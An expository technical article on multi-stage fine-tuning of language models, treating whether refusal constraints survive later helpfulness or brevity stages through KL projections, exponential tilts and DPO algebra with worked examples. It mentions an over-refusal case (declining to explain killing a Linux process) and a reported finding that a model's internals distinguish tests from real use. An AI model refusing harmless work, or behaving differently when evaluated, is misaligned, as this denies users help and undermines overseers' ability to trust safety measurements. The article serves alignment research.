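# When successive rounds of fine-tuning preserve or erase earlier behavioural constraints

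## Fine-tuning in stages and what it means for a constraint to survive

Developers make a language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In post-training, they make the model usable through several rounds of further training, or fine-tuning, on smaller and more selective data. Each round, or stage, has its own data and objective, and starts from the weights the previous stage produced. One stage may train the model to follow instructions, another to refuse help with weapons, and a later one to write in a company's house style. The refusals are not guaranteed to survive the house-style training.

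### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

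OpenAI set the pattern for fine-tuning in stages with InstructGPT in 2022. It trained a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 example answers, fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and then used reinforcement learning to make responses that the reward model scored highly more likely. Recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1 was trained on examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning again. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models in parallel and then training one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3 used nine specialists. Lambert describes a trend towards more steps and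 more algorithms, though recipes still differ a lot between laboratories.

Some of the reasons for adding a stage instead of starting again are practical. Data for helpfulness, safety and honesty come from separate annotation projects, and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing from an already aligned model avoids retraining from scratch whenever a new dataset arrives. Different objectives also use differently formatted data, and *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that combining two objectives in one update takes significantly more memory. Reinforcement learning also needs to start from a model that can already answer a question.

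Customers also add stages, often starting from a released model that has already been through the developer's whole pipeline. They usually don't have access to the developer's safety data, so they can't train on the old and new objectives together. Customers don't always want earlier constraints to survive. Someone trying to remove excessive refusals may find them hard to train away, in which case Lambert suggests starting from the pretrained model.

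### What a stage does to the policy

For each prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. These probabilities, written q(y|x) here, make up the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A behavioural constraint is a requirement on the policy, such as that the model refuse dangerous requests with at least 90% probability.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses. Over N examples, training minimises

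−(1/N) Σ log q(y|x)

An example to which the policy gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset. If none of the examples involves a dangerous request, the loss is the same whether or not the model keeps its refusals. What happens to the refusals then depends on how weight changes made for the training prompts affect the model's responses to other prompts.

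To say how far a stage has moved the policy, one needs a measure of difference between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

which is the average under q of the log-ratio of the two probabilities, and which equals zero only when q and p coincide. Take a dangerous request with just two possible responses. The earlier model p refuses with probability 0.9, the later model q with probability 0.5. Then, with natural logarithms, D(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Swapping the roles gives D(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. So KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the asymmetry grows as p gets close to certain: if p refuses with probability 0.99, the two figures are 1.61 and 0.64. The direction matters because the policy nearest to p within a given set, its projection onto that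 set, can depend on which of the two one minimises.

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself generates. A reward r(x,y) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this can drift towards nonsense that happens to score well, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty. Training maximises

average of r(x,y) − β D(q‖p)

where p is now the reference model, a fixed policy from which the stage pays to depart. It is usually the model with which the stage began. A large β keeps q close to it and a small β leaves room to chase reward. Not every run has this tie to the past. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty as their runs got longer and their rewards harder to game.

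Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same penalised objective with no separate reward model, and in its basic form it generates nothing during training. It needs pairs of responses to a prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and it minimises the average of

−log σ( β [ log q(y⁺|x)/p(y⁺|x) − log q(y⁻|x)/p(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start of a stage q equals p, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

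When fine-tuning runs in stages, the reference model normally changes from one stage to the next. Bhandari and colleagues and Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, both ran pairs of DPO stages and used the model from the end of the first stage as the reference for the second. After a safety stage, the penalty therefore pulls towards the safety-trained policy. This gives refusals only limited protection, because training measures departures from that policy only on the prompts it uses. For this reason, Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot by itself prevent forgetting when the second dataset covers different material from the first.

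Both DPO studies also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only an added correction BA, where B has very few columns and A very few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has 262,144 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bhandari and colleagues trained about 1% of an eight-billion-parameter model this way. It is uncertain whether such results carry over to training all the weights. Plaut got roughly the same results at ranks 16 and 64 but lacked the memory to try a full-rank run.

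### Preserving, commuting and matching joint training

Discussions of sequential training often conflate three questions. The first is whether the earlier constraint still holds to the same degree when the later stage ends, in which case the later stage preserves it. The second is whether the stages would have produced the same policy in the opposite order, in which case they commute. The third is whether the sequence produces the same policy as a single run on all the objectives together.

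A small example shows that fine-tuning stages can commute without preserving a constraint. A model starts out refusing dangerous requests half the time, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 1. A safety stage multiplies those odds by nine, which gives 90% refusals. A friendliness stage, whose data favour going along with the user, divides the odds by three. Safety followed by friendliness gives odds of 9 to 3, or 75%. Friendliness first lowers the refusal rate to 25%, and safety then brings the odds to 9 to 3 again. The stages commute, but the final refusal rate is below 90% in either order. The result of joint training depends on how the two objectives are combined. Applying both at full strength also gives 75%. If each objective gets half the weight, its effect on the log-odds is halved, so the odds become √3 to 1 and the model refuses about 63% of the time.

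Suppose instead that the safety examples still teach 90% refusals, but all their answers are curt, including those to harmless questions. The friendliness examples contain only harmless questions with warm answers, and we assume that they leave the refusal rate unchanged (a generous assumption, since harmless data can weaken refusals). Training on safety and then friendliness gives a warm model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests, while the reverse order gives a curt model with the same refusal rate. The stages therefore do not commute, even though the friendliness stage preserves the constraint. Training on the pooled examples would give a third model, warm about half the time if the two sets of harmless questions are the same size.

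So evidence on one question doesn't settle the others, and it helps to check which one an experiment addresses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, trained models on several intermediate software-engineering tasks before a target task. Depending on the order, performance on the target rose by up to 6% or fell by up to 4%. This is evidence about commutation, because if the stages commuted, order would have made no difference beyond the noise between runs. It doesn't show whether any particular constraint survived.

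Fernando and colleagues prove that DPO followed by SFT can do worse than optimising the two losses jointly. They measure the result by a weighted sum, λ times the DPO loss plus (1 − λ) times the SFT loss. Datasets exist for which the sequence ends a constant distance above the best achievable value of that sum, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1 and however long the two equal-length stages run. A toy illustration in the paper shows the mechanism, with the parameters moving to the optimum of one loss and then to the optimum of the other, bypassing a region that is good for both. The proof assumes a simplified model, a softmax over fixed features, and does not establish how often real datasets resemble the constructed ones.

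Experiments disagree on whether training in stages does worse than training on everything jointly. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) split a training budget of a trillion tokens into three stages, for language, image understanding and image generation, and tried all six orders. None matched joint training on visual tasks. Mixing 12.5% of earlier data back into later stages helped slightly but still left a large gap. These were pretraining stages, which are far longer than fine-tuning stages. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026), on detecting mental-health problems and emotions in text, found that fine-tuning on one task after another clearly beat joint fine-tuning, which suffered from interference between tasks. The best order depended on the task. Joint training is therefore a useful point of comparison but not an upper limit on performance, at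 least as people carry it out in practice.

In Plaut's experiments, most of the gain from a safety stage remained after a later helpfulness stage. Reversing the order produced a different policy. Training on both objectives together produced just another point on the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

### How to tell whether a constraint has survived

The obvious way to measure whether a constraint survives is to send the model a fixed set of dangerous requests before and after the later stage and compare the refusal rates. On this measure alone, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Some chat models of 2023 came close to doing that. Lambert reproduces a reply that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process because one should not harm processes "or any other living being". Developers therefore report two rates. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus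 5, Anthropic gave the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of refusals on benign ones. It also treated single requests separately from longer conversations, which is sensible because a constraint can hold on the first message and fail on the tenth.

An average refusal rate can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses. A model that refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests both before and after a stage may have started answering ten that it used to refuse, and refusing ten that it used to answer. The new refusals don't help a developer who is worried about one of the requests the model now answers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make this argument about factual knowledge, and count forgetting item by item, as the share of questions that a model got right before a stage and wrong after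 it. These counts need a correction for chance, because two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show 25% "forgetting" between them. Counts of lost refusals need a similar correction, because an unchanged model that refuses each request with probability 0.9 will, if sampled twice, refuse the first time and comply the second on about 9% of the requests. After correcting for chance, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across widely used post-training pipelines, less than earlier work on sequential training had suggested. But they measured knowledge, and refusals may not follow the same pattern.

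Refusal is sometimes the wrong thing to count. Plaut studied models that act through simulated tools. One task is to send a fire engine to a burning building, where refusing might be the least safe response. A second language model reads the full record of the agent's actions and grades their safety from 0 to 3. Harmfulness scores like these can distinguish reckless actions from careful ones, but they also reflect the judge's quirks, so Plaut trained on one judge's scores and tested with another's. They also need to be paired with a helpfulness score, since total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness.

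Measuring preference margins doesn't require generating text. For a fixed pair of responses, Bhandari and colleagues compute β times the bracket in the DPO loss, always using the original model as the reference so that numbers from different stages share a scale. A positive margin means that training has widened the gap in favour of the preferred response. They report both the mean margin and the relative accuracy, which is the share of pairs whose margin is positive. In one run that trained on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, which on its own would suggest that helpfulness had improved, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The two measures can disagree because a few large margins can raise the mean even when most margins are negative. For example, margins of 3.0, −0.2 and −0.2 have a higher mean than margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5,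 but only one of them is positive.

A more serious problem with margins is that they compare only two given responses, while the model can produce others. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and lowers the rejected one more. The margin grows, but the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data. A policy can therefore increasingly favour a refusal over a particular harmful answer while refusing less often.

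The last common measure is the share of an earlier gain that remains. Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

[safety(S, then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

where S is a safety stage and H a helpfulness stage. A value of 1 means that the second stage cost no safety, and 0 that it undid the first completely. The baseline is the model trained on helpfulness alone. The untouched starting model would be the more obvious choice, but its score reflects whatever its developers had done earlier, and the point is to compare the actual loss with the loss that helpfulness training could have caused. When safety training achieves little, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes unstable.

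Persistence also doesn't measure the absolute level of a behaviour. Suppose safety training alone gives 92% refusals, helpfulness training alone 20%, and the sequence 81%. Persistence is 61/72, or about 0.85, which looks good, but the model still fails a requirement of 90% refusals. A high value can also mean that the second stage barely worked, which Plaut considers unlikely for those experiments but does not rule out. Checking whether the later objective improved as much as it should have would test for this.

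All of these measures except margins rely on the model behaving the same in tests as in use. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. If these effects grow, a refusal rate that holds steady between stages could reflect the model recognising the test as much as the constraint surviving.

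## Projecting one probability distribution onto a set of others

A requirement such as "refuse dangerous requests at least 90% of the time" permits many policies. One policy refuses every request, while another refuses 90% of dangerous requests and otherwise behaves as the model did before. A developer who adds a safety stage usually wants something close to the second policy. If KL divergence measures the change, finding that policy is a projection, which means choosing the policy nearest to the starting policy from all those that meet the requirement. The theory does this for one prompt at a time, so q(y) below is short for q(y|x).

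### Two meanings of "nearest"

Because KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two projections. Let p be the starting distribution and C a set of distributions. The I-projection of p onto C is the member q of C that minimises D(q‖p), and the M-projection is the member that minimises D(p‖q). The term "I-projection" comes from *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975), where "I-divergence" means KL divergence.

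Suppose a model gives a short correct answer to some question 50% of the time, a long correct answer 49% of the time and a wrong answer 1% of the time, so that p = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Let C contain only two policies: a narrow one, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and a loose one, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30).

| Policy q | D(q‖p) | D(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Loose | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The I-projection is the narrow policy and the M-projection is the loose one. D(q‖p) averages under q, so the loose policy's wrong answers, which are very rare under p, add 0.30 ln 30 ≈ 1.02 to its divergence, while dropping the long answer adds nothing directly to the narrow policy's. D(p‖q) averages under p, so the lost long answers add 0.49 ln 49 ≈ 1.91 to the narrow policy's divergence, while the loose policy's many wrong answers add almost nothing because they are rare under p. *Whatever Remains Must Be True*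 (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard labels for these tendencies. Minimising D(q‖p) is "zero-forcing", since it pushes q towards zero wherever p is small. Minimising D(p‖q) is "mass-covering", since q must put some probability everywhere that p does, even if some of it falls on poor responses.

Supervised fine-tuning is an M-projection in which p is the distribution of training examples, not the earlier model. If p̂(y) is the share of examples with response y, the SFT loss equals D(p̂‖q) plus the entropy of p̂. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimizing the loss minimizes the divergence over C, the set of distributions the network can represent. For this reason, Csiszar and Shields (2004) call maximum likelihood a "reverse I-projection" in their tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics*.

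### Exclusions, fixed averages and bounds

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, express requirements on a language model as sets of distributions. In their example, every text must be about sport and half of the texts must mention a female character. The sport requirement can be checked on each text separately, but the requirement about female characters applies to the whole distribution, so no single text can satisfy or violate it.

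The running example is a model with three possible responses to a dangerous request. It refuses with probability 0.2, gives safe general advice with probability 0.3 and gives harmful instructions with probability 0.5, so p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

A developer might want to exclude the harmful instructions outright. The I-projection then deletes them and rescales the rest, which gives (0.4, 0.6, 0). To see why, let A be the probability that p gives to the allowed responses and let p* be p restricted to them, so that p*(y) = p(y)/A. For any q that uses only allowed responses,

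D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) − ln A

The last term is the same for every such q, so the minimum is at q = p*, with divergence −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Dymetman calls p* the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Kruszewski and colleagues use it as the target when they train a model to write formal proofs. In their case, p* gives zero probability to proofs that a checker rejects and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. The M-projection cannot single out a policy here, because every policy in the set gives zero probability to something that p does half the time, so D(p‖q) is infinite for all of them.

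Another option is to fix an average. Attach a number f(y), called a feature, to each response, and require

Σ q(y) f(y) = α

A moment constraint fixes the average of a feature f at a chosen value α. If f is 1 for harmful instructions and 0 for everything else, its average is the probability of a harmful instruction, and α = 0.1 sets that probability to 10%. The feature could also be the length of a response or a toxicity score.

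Most written requirements are bounds on an average, such as "at most 10%" or "at least 90%". If the starting policy p already meets the bound, it is its own projection. Otherwise the projection lies exactly on the bound, so the bound acts as a fixed average. To see why, suppose a policy q did better than the bound required. Mixing in a little of p would give a policy that still met the bound and was closer to p, because D(q‖p) is convex in q and zero at p, so q could not be the projection.

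The set is convex in all three cases, meaning any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Csiszar shows that an I-projection onto a convex set is unique if it exists. The set of two policies in the earlier example was not convex.

### Why the nearest policy is an exponential tilt

To find the I-projection onto a moment constraint, minimise Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] subject to Σ q(y) f(y) = α and Σ q(y) = 1. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, does this with Lagrange multipliers. With λ for the average and ν for the total, setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

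ln [q(y)/p(y)] + 1 − λ f(y) − ν = 0

and therefore

q(y) = p(y) exp(λ f(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(λ f(y))

This is an exponential tilt of p. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends only on that outcome's feature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With several averages, the exponent becomes a sum with one λ for each average.

In the running example, reducing harmful instructions from 50% to 10% lowers their odds from 1:1 to 1:9, so exp(λ) = 1/9 and λ = −ln 9 ≈ −2.20. The reweighted numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.056, and dividing them by their sum, 0.556, gives (0.36, 0.54, 0.10). The divergence from p is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368. Because the constraint concerned only harm, refusals and safe advice stay in the ratio 2:3, and the refusal rate is still only 36%.

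The M-projection onto this constraint is also (0.36, 0.54, 0.10). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits both divergences in a way that explains the agreement. Let harmful responses have probability c under p and z under q. Write p₁ and q₁ for the two distributions among harmful responses only, and p₀ and q₀ for those among the rest. Then

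D(q‖p) = D(z‖c) + z D(q₁‖p₁) + (1 − z) D(q₀‖p₀)

where D(z‖c) compares just the two-way splits between harmful and other responses. The other direction is the same with p and q exchanged and with c in place of z as the weight. Once the constraint has fixed z, either divergence is smallest when the proportions within each group stay as they were.

The two directions give different results once features have more than two values. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.90, gives a mildly harmful answer with probability 0.09 and gives a severely harmful one with probability 0.01. If these have severity scores of 0, 1 and 10, the average severity is 0.19. Suppose the constraint requires an average of 0.05. The I-projection reduces the probability of the severe answer to about 0.000017. The M-projection divides each probability by 1 + ν(f(y) − α), for a suitable ν, instead of multiplying it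 by an exponential. It leaves the severe answer at about 0.00078, some 47 times as high, and compensates by cutting the mild answer further. Both projections meet the required average, but a service receiving 100,000 such requests would give about two severe answers under the I-projection and 78 under the M-projection.

The exponential can also amplify rare responses. If a faulty scorer gives a reward of 10 to a response with probability 0.01 and zero to all the others, multiplying each probability by exp(reward) and renormalising raises that response's probability to more than 99%. Reward training therefore doesn't always suppress rare responses, even though it is called "zero-forcing". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that in training with a KL penalty, the reward, the reference model and the penalty's strength together determine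 the target distribution, so labels for how a policy fits a given target are an incomplete description of the training.

### Solving for the strength or choosing it

The penalised objective of reinforcement learning has a tilt as its solution too. Let

p_β(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z again the total that normalises it. Then ln [q(y)/p(y)] = ln [q(y)/p_β(y)] + r(y)/β − ln Z. Averaging under q and rearranging gives

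average of r(y) − β D(q‖p) = β ln Z − β D(q‖p_β)

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes at q = p_β, which is therefore the unique maximum. Dymetman proves the result this way. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) trace the formula to a 1966 paper by Kullback and Khairat and to Csiszar's paper. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) note that DPO has the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards.

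The exponent is λ f(y) for a moment constraint and r(y)/β for a reward, so the two policies have the same form. With a moment constraint, one picks the level α and solves for λ, whereas with a reward, one picks β, which determines the level.

Take a reward of −1 for harmful instructions and 0 for anything else. In the running example, β = 1 reduces harm from 50% to 27%. Reaching 10% takes β = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. Keep that β for other requests, and the odds of harm fall by a factor of nine on each:

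| Harm before | After the reward stage (β = 0.455) | λ needed for exactly 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | −4.39 |
| 50% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0 |

A constraint on each request would change the policy a lot in the worst case and not at all in the best one. The reward stage instead applies the same push to every request, even where the policy was already good enough. Running it again with the new policy as its reference would push the policy further, whereas projecting a second time onto the same constraint would change nothing.

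Developers often measure an average over many requests, which is an intermediate case. Minimising the average divergence over prompts, subject to a single overall rate of harm, gives the same λ for every prompt by the same derivation. The result is a reward stage whose strength is calculated from the required rate of harm. Dymetman likewise recommends thinking in terms of a target rate of valid responses, because β is hard to interpret. With a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for others, 1/β is the log-odds of the target rate minus the log-odds of the starting rate.

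For more complicated features there is usually no formula for λ, so Khalifa and colleagues find it numerically, without further training. They sample many texts from the original model, weight each one by exp(λ f(y)), compute the weighted average of f, and adjust λ until that average is close enough to α.

A tilt of finite strength can neither exclude responses nor introduce new ones. As β approaches zero, the tilt for a valid-or-invalid reward approaches the filtered model, but at any positive β invalid responses keep some probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that the optimal policy only reweights responses that the reference model already supports. In practice a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so the limit on new responses is less restrictive than it sounds, though a response with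 probability 10⁻¹² will almost never be sampled.

### The Pythagorean identity

Let p* be the I-projection of p onto a moment constraint. Csiszar's paper contains the identity that every policy q meeting the constraint satisfies

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) + D(p*‖p)

The tilted distribution p* satisfies ln [p*(y)/p(y)] = λ f(y) − ln Z. Averaging this under any q that meets the constraint gives D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) + λα − ln Z. The last two terms don't depend on q, and setting q = p* shows that they sum to D(p*‖p). Hence D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) + D(p*‖p). Since D(q‖p*) is never negative, p* minimises D(q‖p) under the constraint.

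We can check this numerically with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives harmful instructions 10% of the time, as p* = (0.36, 0.54, 0.10) does, but refuses much more often. The divergence of q from p* is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.36) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.54) ≈ 0.130. The divergence of q from p is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.498, which equals 0.130 plus the divergence of p* from p, 0.368.

The name comes from geometry. If KL divergence stands in for squared distance, p, p* and q form a triangle with a right angle at p*, as when one drops a perpendicular from a point to a plane. For fine-tuning, the identity splits the total change into an unavoidable part and an optional part. Any policy that holds harm at 10% must move at least 0.368 from the original, and this q moved a further 0.130 by favouring refusals over safe advice.

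For a general convex set, Csiszar proves an inequality instead:

D(q‖p) ≥ D(q‖p*) + D(p*‖p)

Because the set is convex, a small step from p* towards q gives a mixture that is still in the set, so its divergence from p cannot be lower than that of p*. The divergence initially changes at the rate D(q‖p) − D(q‖p*) − D(p*‖p), which therefore cannot be negative. If the set is defined by fixing an average and p* gives every response some probability, a small step in the opposite direction also stays in the set. The rate must then be zero, which gives the identity D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) + D(p*‖p).

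The inequality can be strict when the constraint is a bound. If harm may be at most 10% and q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the projection is still (0.36, 0.54, 0.10). But D(q‖p) is now about 0.598, while the divergences of q from the projection and of the projection from p add up to 0.120 + 0.368 = 0.488. The gap of 0.110 is the strength of the tilt, 2.20, times the 0.05 by which q's harm probability falls below the bound. If the set is not convex, the inequality can fail. In the example with the narrow and the loose policy, the loose one lies 0.78 from p, far less than 0.62 + 1.90 = 2.52, the distance from p to the narrow policy plus the distance between the two policies.

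Csiszar also constructs a case, with infinitely many moment constraints on a continuous range of outcomes, in which the identity fails. This failure doesn't affect language models with finitely many constraints, because they have finitely many responses of bounded length. The identity matters for training in stages because it determines the effect of repeated projection.

### What the idealisation assumes

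These results assume that a fine-tuning stage produces exactly the tilted distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues call this a "simplifying assumption", but it combines three assumptions.

The most basic assumption is that the model can represent any distribution over responses. Computing the tilt directly is infeasible because, as Wang and colleagues note, Z is a sum over all possible token sequences. Khalifa and colleagues can calculate how much likelier the target makes one text than another, but they can't sample from it, so they train a network (GPT-2 in their experiments) to approximate it by minimising D(p*‖q). Their method uses an I-projection to define the target and an M-projection to fit it.

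As β shrinks, the ideal tilt approaches the filtered model, but a network that can't represent the target may collapse onto a few valid responses instead. Dymetman gives an example with five responses. Three are valid, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate policy is 93% valid and keeps those three in almost their original proportions. Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. If these were the only policies available, optimising the penalised objective would select the varied one at moderate β and the concentrated one once β fell below about 0.06.

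The theory also assumes exact optimisation. Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps using a finite sample, and stops when the budget runs out or a validation score levels off. The formula covers even a response with probability one in a million, but a sample of 100,000 responses will probably not include it, so that training run won't directly adjust its probability.

Finally, the theory treats each prompt separately, as if the model were a table with a row for each prompt. One can raise q(y|x) for one prompt without changing the distribution for any other. A prompt that a stage never trains on keeps its starting distribution exactly, so a stage of only harmless questions would leave every refusal of a dangerous request unchanged. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it uses the same weights for all prompts.

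## When reward-based stages give the same model in either order

A reward stage that reaches its exact optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so two such stages produce the same model in either order if three other conditions hold. Each stage's data must cover all the responses, its penalty must use the previous stage's output as the reference model, and its reward and β must be the same whether it comes first or second. Even then, the second stage can weaken a constraint that the first one established.

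### Why the order drops out

Let the first stage start from p, with reward r₁ and penalty coefficient β₁. Its optimum is

q₁(y) = p(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁) / Z₁

The second stage has reward r₂ and coefficient β₂, and takes q₁ as its reference model. Its optimum is a tilt of q₁:

q₁₂(y) = q₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β₂) / Z₂ = p(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂) / (Z₁Z₂)

Swapping the stages changes neither the sum in the exponent nor Z₁Z₂, since that product is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Both orders therefore produce the same policy, and the same is true for any number of stages.

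The same policy is the optimum of a single run that starts from p and maximises

average of [r₁(y) + (β₁/β₂) r₂(y)] − β₁ D(q‖p)

So the sequence matches joint training on this weighted sum of the rewards, but not on one that halves both weights.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a KL-penalised stage as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence and the tuned policy is the posterior. On this view, the stages commute because updating on two pieces of evidence gives the same posterior in either order, provided the second stage uses the first stage's tuned policy as its reference model.

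For DPO there is a separate proof, by Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. The DPO loss depends on the trained policy only through its log-ratio to the reference, f(y) = log [q(y)/p(y)]. The f that minimises the loss therefore depends on the preference data and β, and is the same for every reference model. Each dataset adds its own f to the log-probabilities, up to normalisation, wherever it comes in the sequence. The proof doesn't require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Tamine and colleagues wanted to work out how much each dataset contributes to a model, and additivity makes that much cheaper. For ten datasets, ten training runs do the work of the 1,023 that one would need to train a model on every combination. (The reconstruction multiplies policies together, an operation that also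 matters for model merging.)

### Commuting stages can still weaken safety

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways: a refusal, a careful answer that leaves out the hazardous details, and an unguarded answer that includes them. The original model gives these probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A safety stage multiplies the first two by 8, and a helpfulness stage multiplies the last two by 4. A later brevity stage multiplies the refusal and the unguarded answer by 3, because the careful answer is long.

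| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Unguarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Safety only | 0.356 | 0.533 | 0.111 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.059 | 0.353 | 0.588 |
| Safety and helpfulness, either order | 0.121 | 0.727 | 0.152 |
| All three stages, any order | 0.235 | 0.471 | 0.294 |

With safety first, the numbers before rescaling go from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (1.6, 2.4, 0.5) and then to (1.6, 9.6, 2.0). With helpfulness first, they go through (0.2, 1.2, 2.0) and end at the same values. The careful answer gains most because both stages favour it.

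The stages produce the same final model in either order, but when helpfulness training comes second, it raises the probability of an unguarded answer from 11.1% to 15.2%. If the developer's limit was 12%, the model met it after the safety stage but exceeds it after helpfulness training. On Plaut's measure, about 92% of the safety gain persists. A developer who ran the safety stage last would get the same model, but would see unguarded answers fall from 59% to 15% in that stage and might report it as a success.

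A short formula gives the size of the change. Let F(y) be the factor by which a later stage multiplies response y. The stage multiplies the odds of an unguarded answer by

(average of F among unguarded answers) / (average of F among all other responses)

with both averages taken under the policy as it was before the stage. The helpfulness stage has F = 4 for unguarded answers. Among the others, F is 1 for refusals and 4 for careful answers, and after safety training this averages 2.8. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 4/2.8 ≈ 1.43, from 1:8 to 1:5.6. A later stage preserves the rate of unguarded answers exactly when the two averages are equal.

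The brevity reward fails this test even though it makes no reference to safety. The brevity stage nearly doubles the rate of unguarded answers, from 15% to 29%, because warnings and caveats take up space. If half the responses of each kind had been short and half long, brevity would have doubled the unnormalised weight of all three kinds, and the safety figures would have stayed the same. The effect on safety depends on how the rewarded style correlates with harm among the model's own responses.

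Strengthening the helpfulness stage here, even to a factor far above 4, would never raise unguarded answers above 17%, because the stage rewards careful and unguarded answers equally and so keeps the 4.8 to 1 ratio that safety training produced. A small preference for the unguarded answer removes this limit. If the helpfulness reward is 1 for an unguarded answer, 0.8 for a careful one and 0 for a refusal, unguarded answers overtake careful ones once β falls below 0.2/ln 4.8 ≈ 0.13. At β = 0.01, almost every response is unguarded. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that where the reward prefers one response to another, a small enough β overcomes any finite opposing bias in the reference model.

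### Which model the penalty refers to

Suppose the helpfulness stage starts from the safety-trained weights, but its penalty is mistakenly measured from the original model. The optimum is then the original policy tilted by the helpfulness reward, (0.059, 0.353, 0.588). The safety-trained policy supplies only the starting weights and isn't part of the objective, so a short run may keep some of the safety training, but a run that reaches the optimum keeps none. If safety comes last, with the same mistake, the model ends at 11% unguarded answers and loses the helpfulness training instead. The stages no longer commute, because the last one alone determines the optimum.

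If the second stage uses the correct reference policy, it does not need the first stage's reward or data, because that policy already contains their effect. At least in this idealised setting, a customer can therefore fine-tune a released model and keep its safety tilt without access to the developer's safety data.

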